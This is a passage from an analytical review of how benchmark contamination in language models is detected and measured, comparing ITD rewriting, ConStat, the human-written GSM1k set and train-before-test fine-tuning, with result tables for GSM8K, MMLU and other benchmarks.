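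Sixteen of the 20 update strategies that Sun and colleagues tested are meant to preserve each question's meaning, for example by swapping in synonyms, translating the question or reordering the options. The other four have a language model write new questions based on the old ones. The table compares ITD-style rewriting with leaving the benchmark unchanged. Its results are averages over the ten models, which have 3 to 34 billion parameters.

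| Benchmark | Fidelity, ITD | Resistance, mild: ITD | Resistance, mild: unchanged | Resistance, intensive: ITD | Resistance, intensive: unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.846 | 0.937 | 0.923 | 0.917 | 0.870 |
| MMLU | 0.836 | 0.899 | 0.882 | 0.877 | 0.852 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.791 | 0.829 | 0.794 | 0.742 | 0.687 |
| GSM8K | 0.811 | 0.768 | 0.748 | 0.771 | 0.737 |
| RepliQA | 0.963 | 0.801 | 0.709 | 0.727 | 0.597 |

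On MMLU, rewriting the questions changed a clean model's results on 16.4% of the items. That is more than the leak had changed on the original questions, even under intensive contamination, and rewriting removed only a small part of the leak's effect.

The results for mild and intensive contamination may be so close because the model sees each benchmark item three times under both recipes. According to an appendix to Sun and colleagues' paper, the mild mixture contains three copies of each item.

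A rewritten question can have low fidelity even if it still asks the same thing. Putting an irrelevant web link in front of GSM8K problems changed 11.5% of the results, compared with 18.9% for ITD, so much of ITD's effect on GSM8K could be ordinary sensitivity to any edit. On MMLU the link changed only 5.2% of results, so the rewording itself probably matters more there.

High fidelity can also be misleading, because when a model fails nearly every question in both versions, its results match even if the rewriting is poor. RepliQA's questions are about invented people and places, so clean models get most of them wrong. One of the ten models, Yi-1.5-34B, gained 92.9 points from intensive contamination, so its clean score was at most 7.1%.

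The selection of clean models is another weak point. Sun and colleagues started with 14 models and excluded four that at least one of three detectors had flagged. If the detectors missed earlier contamination in the other ten, some of the "clean" results would have come from memory, and fidelity would look lower than it is.

Other strategies improved resistance more but lowered fidelity further. On MMLU, having a language model write new questions about the same basic facts raised resistance to 0.971 and 0.965, while fidelity fell to 0.655. One of the new items, about the philosophical definition of a moral wrong, had an incorrect generated answer. A strategy that adds context and extra options turned TruthfulQA's "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States, which made the original answer wrong.

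### Why the total score may hardly move

A model's total score can stay almost the same even when many individual results change, because items that go from wrong to right offset those that go from right to wrong. This may be why ITD barely lowered clean scores in Chai and colleagues' tests.

If rewriting changes 16.4% of results and lowers the score by 1.7 points, as it did for Llama 2 before its training, about 9% of the items go from right to wrong and about 7% from wrong to right. This is tolerable for an evaluator who only wants the average score, but not for one who wants to know which questions a model can answer.

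The changes also add noise to the average. If results change independently and are equally likely to change in either direction, the 95% margin on the change in a clean model's score is about 2.7 points for 850 MMLU questions and 2.3 for all of GSM8K. Chance alone could therefore explain Mistral's 2.0-point fall with all of GSM8K rewritten, but not Phi-3's 6.8-point fall.

Rewriting only the items a detector flags preserves more of the original test than rewriting every item. For Phi-3, 53.2% of the MMLU sample was flagged. If flagged questions are no more sensitive to rewording than the rest, rewriting only those would give a test with a fidelity of about 0.91, compared with 0.84 if every question were rewritten.

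### Comparing two models

ITD preserves more of the original test for some models than for others. On GSM8K, Phi-3 answered about 700 rewritten problems and Mistral answered one. If the rewrites are slightly harder than the originals, they lower Phi-3's score but not Mistral's. The detector's errors also skew comparisons between models. If it misses many memorised items for a model, that model's score stays inflated, and if it raises many false alarms, the model takes a more heavily altered test.

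In Zhu and colleagues' results, the ranking was the same under each rule. Mistral led Phi-3 on the MMLU sample by 3.5 points with the original questions, 5.6 with the detector and 4.9 with every question rewritten. A change of one or two points would matter more if the models' scores were closer.

The shared store of rewrites solves only part of this problem. Two models can still get different wordings if an item goes through more rewrites for one than for the other. If the detector flags an item for only one model, the other gets the original. It would be fairer to rewrite every item that the detector flags for any model and give all the models the same test.

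Comparing several models reduces the amount of rewriting a detector avoids. If the detector flags 53% of the items for each of two models, and the flags are independent, 78% of the items need rewriting. The share is smaller if the detector tends to flag the same items for both, but adding more models can only increase it. Under the flag-everything rule, each item is rewritten only once, however many models are tested.

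Storing rewrites also reduces repeated checking, since a person has to correct a faulty item only once. Zhu and colleagues announced the release of more than 4,000 GSM8K rewrites and 2,500 MMLU rewrites, so a later evaluator could start without generating new ones. Once published, however, these rewrites can enter training data like any other benchmark.

### When a detector pays

Low contamination saves money only if the detector also has few false alarms. Suppose a tenth of each benchmark has leaked and the detector has the error rates measured on Llama 2. It would flag about 7% of GSM8K, or 97 problems. On the full MMLU it would flag about 35%, or nearly 4,900 questions. Most of those would be false alarms if the flags on held-out questions were wrong. A short list of flagged items is a real saving only if the detector has not missed most of the leaked items.

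A detector saves more calls when items need several rounds of rewriting, because the rewriting can stop as soon as an item passes. If one rewrite per item is enough, a detector that flags half of the benchmark saves at most half of the calls, and repeated checks can cancel that saving.

A detector is most useful when rewritten questions take a long time to check. A specialist may need an hour to confirm that a rewritten research-level question still has the same answer, and the MATH results suggest that rewriting goes wrong more often on harder problems. If only one model is being tested and it has seen little of such a benchmark, a detector could save weeks of work. When many models are being ranked on GSM8K, rewriting and checking all 1,319 problems once would probably take less work than calibrating a detector for every model.

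## Other ways to measure severity

When a model's score drops only slightly on rewritten test items, its memorisation may be mild or severe. An evaluator can try to tell which by estimating the score the model would get without contamination, either by testing it on comparable new questions or by comparing it with other models. If such estimates are good enough, Zhu and colleagues go too far in calling the distinction impossible to make without a contamination detector.

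### How ConStat estimates inflation

In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) define contamination by its effect on the score instead of its cause. Under their definition, a model is contaminated if it does better on a benchmark than its results on similar questions would predict. This can happen because test items leaked, or because a developer trained many versions of a model and released the one with the best benchmark score. Dekoninck et al. argue that very large training sets almost always contain some test items, so knowing that a training set contains them does little to show whether a score is reliable.

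The method compares the benchmark with a reference benchmark, a second set of questions that tests the same ability. Two sets of questions are rarely equally hard, so ConStat uses other models to correct for the difference:

1. Test a group of reference models on both benchmarks. Dekoninck and colleagues started with 20 and added an imaginary model that guesses at random.
2. Sort the scores on each benchmark separately and pair them by rank, so that the lowest score on one goes with the lowest on the other, and so on. The two scores in a pair can belong to different models.
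3. Fit a smooth curve *H* through the pairs. It converts a score on the reference benchmark into the expected score on the original one.
4. Test the suspect model on both benchmarks and compare its original score with the expected one:

estimated inflation = original score − *H*(reference score)

In their example, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark. Reference models with that score typically get 37% on the original benchmark, but this model gets 72%, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. Subtracting the model's reference score from its original score would have given only 12 points, because the reference questions are much easier.

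ConStat then checks whether chance could explain the result. It uses bootstrapping, which repeats the calculation many times, each time with a random draw of reference models and questions in which some appear more than once and others not at all. This shows how much the estimate depends on particular models and questions. The 95% lower bound is twice the average estimate minus the 95th percentile of the estimates. For example, an average of 8.25 points and a 95th percentile of 12.0 give a lower bound of 4.5 points. The *p*-value is the share of estimates that are more than twice the average.

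Dekoninck and colleagues used three kinds of reference benchmark:

- Rephrased items. GPT-4 Turbo reworded the original questions. A model that does worse than expected on them has learned the exact wording.
- New items of the same kind. GPT-4 Turbo wrote about 1,000 new questions per benchmark, using original ones as examples. A model that copes with rephrased items but not with these has an advantage limited to the benchmark's own items.
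- Another benchmark for the same task, such as MathQA for GSM8K. A model that does worse than expected only here has an advantage limited to one style of test.

Dekoninck and colleagues consider contamination worst when the higher scores it produces don't carry over even to rephrased items. Zhu and colleagues seem to use "severe" in almost the opposite way, for models so familiar with the material that rephrasing makes no difference. A model whose score drops sharply when items are rewritten can therefore be a severe case for Dekoninck's team and an easily corrected one for Zhu's.

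### Tests on deliberately contaminated models

To validate ConStat, Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-2 and the chat version of Llama-2-7B on half of each of four benchmarks. They varied the number of epochs, the learning rate and other settings, and in some runs trained on rephrased items instead of the originals. They discarded nine of the 70 models because their training ended in a sudden jump in loss. They measured the true score inflation in the other 61 as the difference in accuracy between the half used for training and the unused half.

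ConStat detected 89.1% of the 46 models trained on the original wording when it used rephrased items as the reference. With new items as the reference, it detected 98.4% of all 61 models, and its estimates accounted for 94% of the variation in true inflation (*r*² = 0.94). Min-K% Prob, the detector in ITD, detected 84.8% of the 46 models and 70.5% of the 61, even though its thresholds came from the unused halves, which an outside evaluator would not have.

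All 61 models were contaminated, so these figures do not include a false-alarm rate. The evidence that ConStat rarely flags clean models comes mainly from simulations, in which its *p*-values were well calibrated.

The detailed GSM8K results are a direct test of the claim that a small drop is ambiguous without a detector. The table shows six of the 18 models, with scores in per cent and the other figures in percentage points.

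| Model and training | Score on trained half | True inflation | Estimate from rephrased items | Estimate from new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, originals, five epochs | 92.1 | 79.4 | 40.4 | 82.8 |
| Llama 2, originals, one epoch | 25.2 | 7.9 | 5.4 | 11.9 |
| Llama 2, rephrased items, five epochs | 64.6 | 50.4 | −6.8 | 55.7 |
| Phi-2, rephrased items, five epochs | 69.2 | 20.0 | −4.1 | 22.3 |
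| Phi-2, rephrased items, one epoch with other data | 60.6 | 6.3 | −2.7 | 6.9 |
| Phi-2, originals, low learning rate | 60.1 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

The estimate from rephrased items is essentially a rewriting drop corrected for difficulty, and it has the same weakness. It failed to detect contamination in six of the 18 models: all four that had trained on rephrased items, one that had trained on the originals for one epoch, and the one with the low learning rate. Where it detected contamination, the estimate from new items was 2.28 times as large on average, so more than half of the inflation had carried over to the new wording.

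Zhu and colleagues worry about cases like the two Phi-2 models trained on rephrased items. One model's score is mildly inflated and the other's much more so, but neither does worse than expected on rephrased items. The new items clearly separate the two, giving estimates of 6.9 and 22.3 points, both close to the true inflation. Mild contamination can therefore be told from severe without a detector, at least for models like these. The method was less precise for the Phi-2 model with the low learning rate. It estimated 2.3 points when the true inflation was 6.5, and that result could have been due to chance.

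ConStat defines inflation more narrowly than the difference between the observed and clean scores, because it excludes any gain that extends to its new items. Tu and colleagues trained models on paraphrased GSM8K problems, and these models did as well on unused GSM8K problems as on the ones they had trained on. ConStat might not flag them if its new items were similar enough to GSM8K. A comparison with other maths benchmarks would be more likely to reveal the contamination, because the more heavily trained models had not improved on those.

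### Two verdicts on Mistral-7B

ITD and ConStat gave very different results for Mistral-7B on GSM8K. ITD's detector flagged 0.1% of the problems, or about one of the 1,319. ConStat used new items as the reference and estimated that the model's score of 39.0% was inflated by 8.25 points, with a lower bound of 4.5 points and a *p*-value of 0.15%.

The two teams probably tested the same model. ConStat's estimate is for version 0.1. Zhu and colleagues give no version number for their "Mistral-7b-base", but they cite the 2023 paper that introduced Mistral 7B, which suggests version 0.1 as well. Even if they used version 0.2, the difference would not matter much, since ConStat's estimate for that version was also significant, at 6.57 points.

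Both teams also tested Phi-3-mini, although Dekoninck and colleagues do not say which variant they used. The table compares the results. ConStat's estimates are in percentage points, and only the estimate of 8.25 is significantly above zero.

| Model and benchmark | Flagged by ITD's detector | ConStat, rephrased items | ConStat, new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 0.1% | −0.87 | 8.25 |
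| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 53.4% | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| Phi-3-mini, GSM8K | 52.8% | −2.03 | −3.39 |
| Phi-3-mini, MMLU | 53.2% | 0.33 | −5.99 |

ConStat found significant inflation only where the detector had flagged almost nothing. The MMLU rows are less comparable than the others, because Dekoninck and colleagues used only 15 of the 57 subjects and Zhu and colleagues used their own sample of 850 questions. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the flagged rate being a measure of score inflation.

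The verdicts on Mistral and GSM8K can both be right because the methods measure different things. Min-K% Prob checks for familiar wording, and ConStat's comparison with rephrased items also finds that Mistral has no advantage tied to the wording. The comparison with new items measures whether the model does equally well on other problems of the same kind. A model could do worse on the new items without having seen the test items if its training data contained close variants of them, or if its developers chose between versions by their GSM8K scores.

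The detector may also have missed the leak, as Zhu and colleagues suspected. If memorised answers alone produced the 8.25 points, Mistral must have memorised about 12% of the problems, or 157 of them. At the miss rate measured on Llama 2, the detector should have flagged about 98 of those, but it flagged one. It could have missed nearly all of them if Mistral was trained on the problems early in pretraining or in a different wording.

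Mistral's results under ITD look like mild contamination, but if ConStat is right, about a fifth of the model's score does not carry over to new problems. Zhu and colleagues were correct that a small drop can hide inflation, but in this case new questions revealed the inflation that their detector missed.

### Where ConStat can go wrong

ConStat's estimates for Phi-3-mini on new items are suspicious for a different reason. They were negative on all four benchmarks, between −3.4 and −7.7 points, so the model did better on GPT-4 Turbo's questions than the other models' results would predict. Microsoft trained the Phi models partly on text from other language models, which may make model-written questions easier for them. If so, the estimates understate the inflation in Phi-3-mini's benchmark scores. Dekoninck and colleagues warn of a similar bias in favour of the model that writes the questions.

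Contaminated reference models also make inflation look smaller. If in-domain training had raised every reference model's GSM8K score by 10 points without helping on the new items, the curve would predict scores that are 10 points too high, and a model with 18 points of inflation would appear to have 8. Dekoninck and colleagues tested each reference model against the others and removed Mistral-7B as a result. But they kept two large Llama models they thought were very probably contaminated on several benchmarks, because removing them could have caused more false alarms. The estimate is therefore relative to a typical level of contamination, which is enough for ranking models but not for estimating how any of them would score without contamination.

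This problem has probably grown since 2024. Instruction data and practice problems are now a normal part of training, so an evaluator may no longer find current models trained without them. Older models can serve as references only within the range of scores they reach.

Comparing scores with those on another benchmark can catch in-domain training that the new items miss, but it can also give implausibly large estimates. With MathQA as the reference, ConStat estimated 39.5 points of inflation on GSM8K for Phi-2, and 48.8 points for a StableLM model that scored only 51.6% on GSM8K. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the format is responsible for Phi-2's result. A model can work through a GSM8K problem in steps, but on MathQA it has to pick an option immediately. A small model that has learned to reason in writing therefore loses this advantage on MathQA, even if it has never seen a GSM8K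 item.

Benchmark scores may have been inflated without a leak for the three highest-ranked 7-billion-parameter models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. In May 2024, ConStat estimated about 7 points of inflation for each model on GSM8K when it used new items, but no significant inflation when it used rephrased ones. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that selection could be the cause, because thousands of models competed and developers often combined existing models and tuned the mixture to score well on benchmarks. If so, there might be no leaked text for a detector to find, even though the scores are inflated.

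### Newly written questions

People, rather than a language model, can write the new items. Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Their benchmark, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems that imitate GSM8K in style and difficulty. The problem writers saw three GSM8K problems as examples and had to write a new one that took a given number of steps to solve, without help from a language model.

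Zhang and colleagues worked hard to match GSM1k to GSM8K. Reviewers checked each draft problem, a second person solved it without seeing the answer, and a separate team audited the result. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed, and Zhang and colleagues dropped another 170 to match the sizes of the answers to those in GSM8K. Other annotators asked to find the one GSM1k problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing.

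GSM8K and GSM1k may not be equally hard. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, but a test this small cannot rule out a difference in difficulty that would shift scores by several points. Zhang and colleagues also found minimal differences between the two benchmarks for GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which could not have trained on GSM8K because their training data predates its 2021 release. However, these models are probably too weak at arithmetic for this to be strong evidence that the problems are equally hard.

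Models in the Mistral and Phi families scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K at almost every size, with the largest drops about 8 points. This supports ConStat's result for Mistral. Phi-2's score fell by 6 points on GSM1k, although ConStat found no inflation with new items. The bias towards questions from a language model could explain the difference, since people wrote GSM1k. Even so, Phi-2 solved more than half of the new problems, so most of its ability was real.

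Sampling error is larger than in a rewriting test because the new problems have no original counterparts. For a model that solves about 40% of the problems, the 95% margin on the difference between the two benchmarks is about 3.8 points. Drops of 6 or 8 points are unlikely to be chance, but a drop of 2 or 3 points in a single model could be, so Zhang and colleagues rely mainly on patterns across model families. Dekoninck and colleagues object that GSM1k comes without a statistical test and that small differences between the benchmarks could explain part of the drops. An evaluator could address both objections by using GSM1k as the reference benchmark in ConStat.

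Zhang and colleagues also compared the drops with how probable each model finds the GSM8K test problems, which is the kind of signal that Min-K% Prob uses. The rank correlation was only 0.36. (The abstract gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation, but the analysis gives it as the correlation itself.) Some models departed far from the pattern:

- Mixtral-8x22b assigned the problems the lowest probability of all the models, and its instruction-tuned version the highest, but the two had similar drops.
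- Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops but found the problems relatively improbable. Its training used synthetic data on the steps of solutions, which may have conveyed how to solve GSM8K problems without containing the problems themselves.
- The Llemma models found the problems very probable but had almost no drop. Their public training data contained a few GSM8K examples, which apparently did not raise their scores.

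Math-Shepherd and Llemma are good evidence that detecting familiar text cannot replace measuring score inflation. A detector would probably flag few problems for Math-Shepherd, whose score was among the most inflated, and many for Llemma, whose score was sound.

The strongest models had little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues think these models reason well enough to solve new problems even if they have seen GSM8K. They point out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, although its developer is unlikely to have filtered the training data for that model alone. But memorisation also can't raise a strong model's score by much. If a model could solve 95% of the problems without any leak, memorising half of the benchmark would add only 2.5 points, which a test of this size could not detect. Several models had passed 95% on GSM8K by June 2024. A small drop for such a model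 shows that its score is roughly right, but its training data may still have included benchmark problems.

New questions also stay new only while they are secret. Zhang and colleagues did not publish GSM1k at first, but to test closed models they had to send the problems to the companies that run them, so they kept a few additional problems back in case of a leak. For research-level questions, writing and checking hundreds of replacements could cost much more than rewriting the old ones. Having a language model write them is far cheaper (Dekoninck and colleagues spent about $300 on all the rephrased and new items for four benchmarks), but this can introduce the bias that seems to affect the Phi models.

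### An earlier checkpoint as the reference

Developers of open models often publish the pretrained model as well as the fine-tuned one. If the leak happened during fine-tuning, the pretrained model can serve as a clean reference with the same architecture and pretraining. Chai and colleagues use such a checkpoint to train small changes to a model's input that suppress memorised answers. They assume the checkpoint is less contaminated than the fine-tuned model, but it need not be clean.

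Measuring inflation requires the stronger assumption that the checkpoint's own score isn't inflated, because the comparison cancels out any inflation the two models share. Suppose a developer fine-tuned Mistral-7B and the new model kept the 8 points of inflation that ConStat found in the original. The two models would have similar GSM8K scores, so the new one would look uncontaminated.

Even with a clean checkpoint, fine-tuning changes more than the model's memory of the test. Dekoninck and colleagues' results contain errors in both directions:

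| Comparison on GSM8K | Score before | Score after | Change | Inflation by another method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base model to chat version | 13.4% | 22.7% | +9.3 | −0.7 (ConStat, new items) |
| Phi-2, one epoch on half of the test | 58.9% | 55.4% | −3.5 | 9.0 (trained half minus unused half) |
| Llama-2-7B chat, five epochs on half of the test | 22.7% | 92.1% | +69.4 | 79.4 (trained half minus unused half) |

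The chat version of Llama 2 gained 9.3 points over the base model, but ConStat found no sign of inflation, so the gain probably reflects useful training. Phi-2 lost 3.5 points even though it had trained on the test problems. The training had damaged its general ability at arithmetic, and the memorised answers only partly made up for this. An evaluator who looked only at the change in score would have suspected the chat model of contamination and cleared Phi-2. Comparing scores works much better for the third model, where the inflation is far larger than any side effect of training.

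A better test is to score both versions of the model on new items as well, and check whether the benchmark score rose more than the score on the new items. This controls for changes in general ability, but it requires a matched set of new questions, as with ConStat or GSM1k.

### Training every model before the test

An evaluator can give all the models a large amount of in-domain training instead of looking for a model without any. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned all 56 of their models and retested them to see how much would remain of the newer models' leads of 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. They trained for three epochs on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and for three epochs on about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K.

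After the training, the newer models' lead was about half a point on each benchmark and no longer significant. Older models had gained far more, which suggests that the newer ones had already had most of the training's benefit.

To check the method, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave copies of older models one epoch of the same training. The copies then led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. When the researchers fine-tuned both groups, the leads shrank to 0.6 points. The method can therefore remove an advantage known to come from preparation.

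Fine-tuning could help with the ambiguous case in Zhu and colleagues' argument, where a model's score hardly falls after rewriting. The evaluator can fine-tune that model along with comparable ones. If it gains much less than the others and loses its lead, the lead probably came from in-domain training. However, a model that already solves nearly every problem would also gain little, so the test is uninformative for such models.

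The method deliberately gives every model the preparation that some had lacked, so every score includes the benefit of that preparation and none is clean. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also validated it only on models with additional task training, not on models that had memorised test answers. Further training may cause some forgetting, as it did in Schaeffer and colleagues' small models, but it isn't guaranteed to remove a leak. If a model still leads after this training, its lead could come from memorised answers or from greater ability.

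Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how closely pairs of benchmarks agreed on the ranking of the models. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76 when they first trained every model on the benchmark's own training set. If there are no ties, two benchmarks then put a random pair of models in the same order 88% of the time, up from 76%. This suggests that unequal preparation had distorted many of the original rankings, though it does not prove that the new ones are correct.

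The study required 1,464 fine-tuned models, none with more than 14 billion parameters. It included only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples, and many difficult recent benchmarks have fewer. It also measures a model's potential after fine-tuning, but a user who runs a model as released needs to know how it performs without fine-tuning.

The choice of training data is another weakness. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 examples from one of several reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. They propose a version that needs no training set and uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely:

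1. Train the model on a single question with a known answer, so that it learns the expected format.
2. Train it on the benchmark questions without their answers. The model answers each question several times, and the answers that agree with the majority earn a reward.

The choice of the single question changed results on MATH-500 by less than one point. Wang and Heckel ran the second stage on half of MATH-500 and tested on the other half to check whether the model was just adapting to the particular test questions. Accuracy on the two halves was almost the same.

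They used the method to compare Qwen2.5-Math-7B with models that other teams had fine-tuned from it to improve reasoning. In published scores, these models led the original by an average of 27 points. The lead almost vanished after every model had gone through the two stages. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's answers and kept a consistent advantage.

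This is fairly strong evidence that much of the reported progress came from familiarity with the task, but it doesn't show how much any of these models had memorised. The majority vote rewards whatever answer a model gives most often, whether memorised or calculated. Memorisation is a real possibility because, in an earlier completion test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could recite the missing part of more than half of the MATH-500 problems. Models derived from it may have inherited the same memories, and training them all in the same way would not reveal this. Shared memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the gap also became small on the 2025 AIME, which took place after Qwen2.5-Math's release. But that competition has only 30 questions, and a model that has gone through the second stage has trained on all of them.
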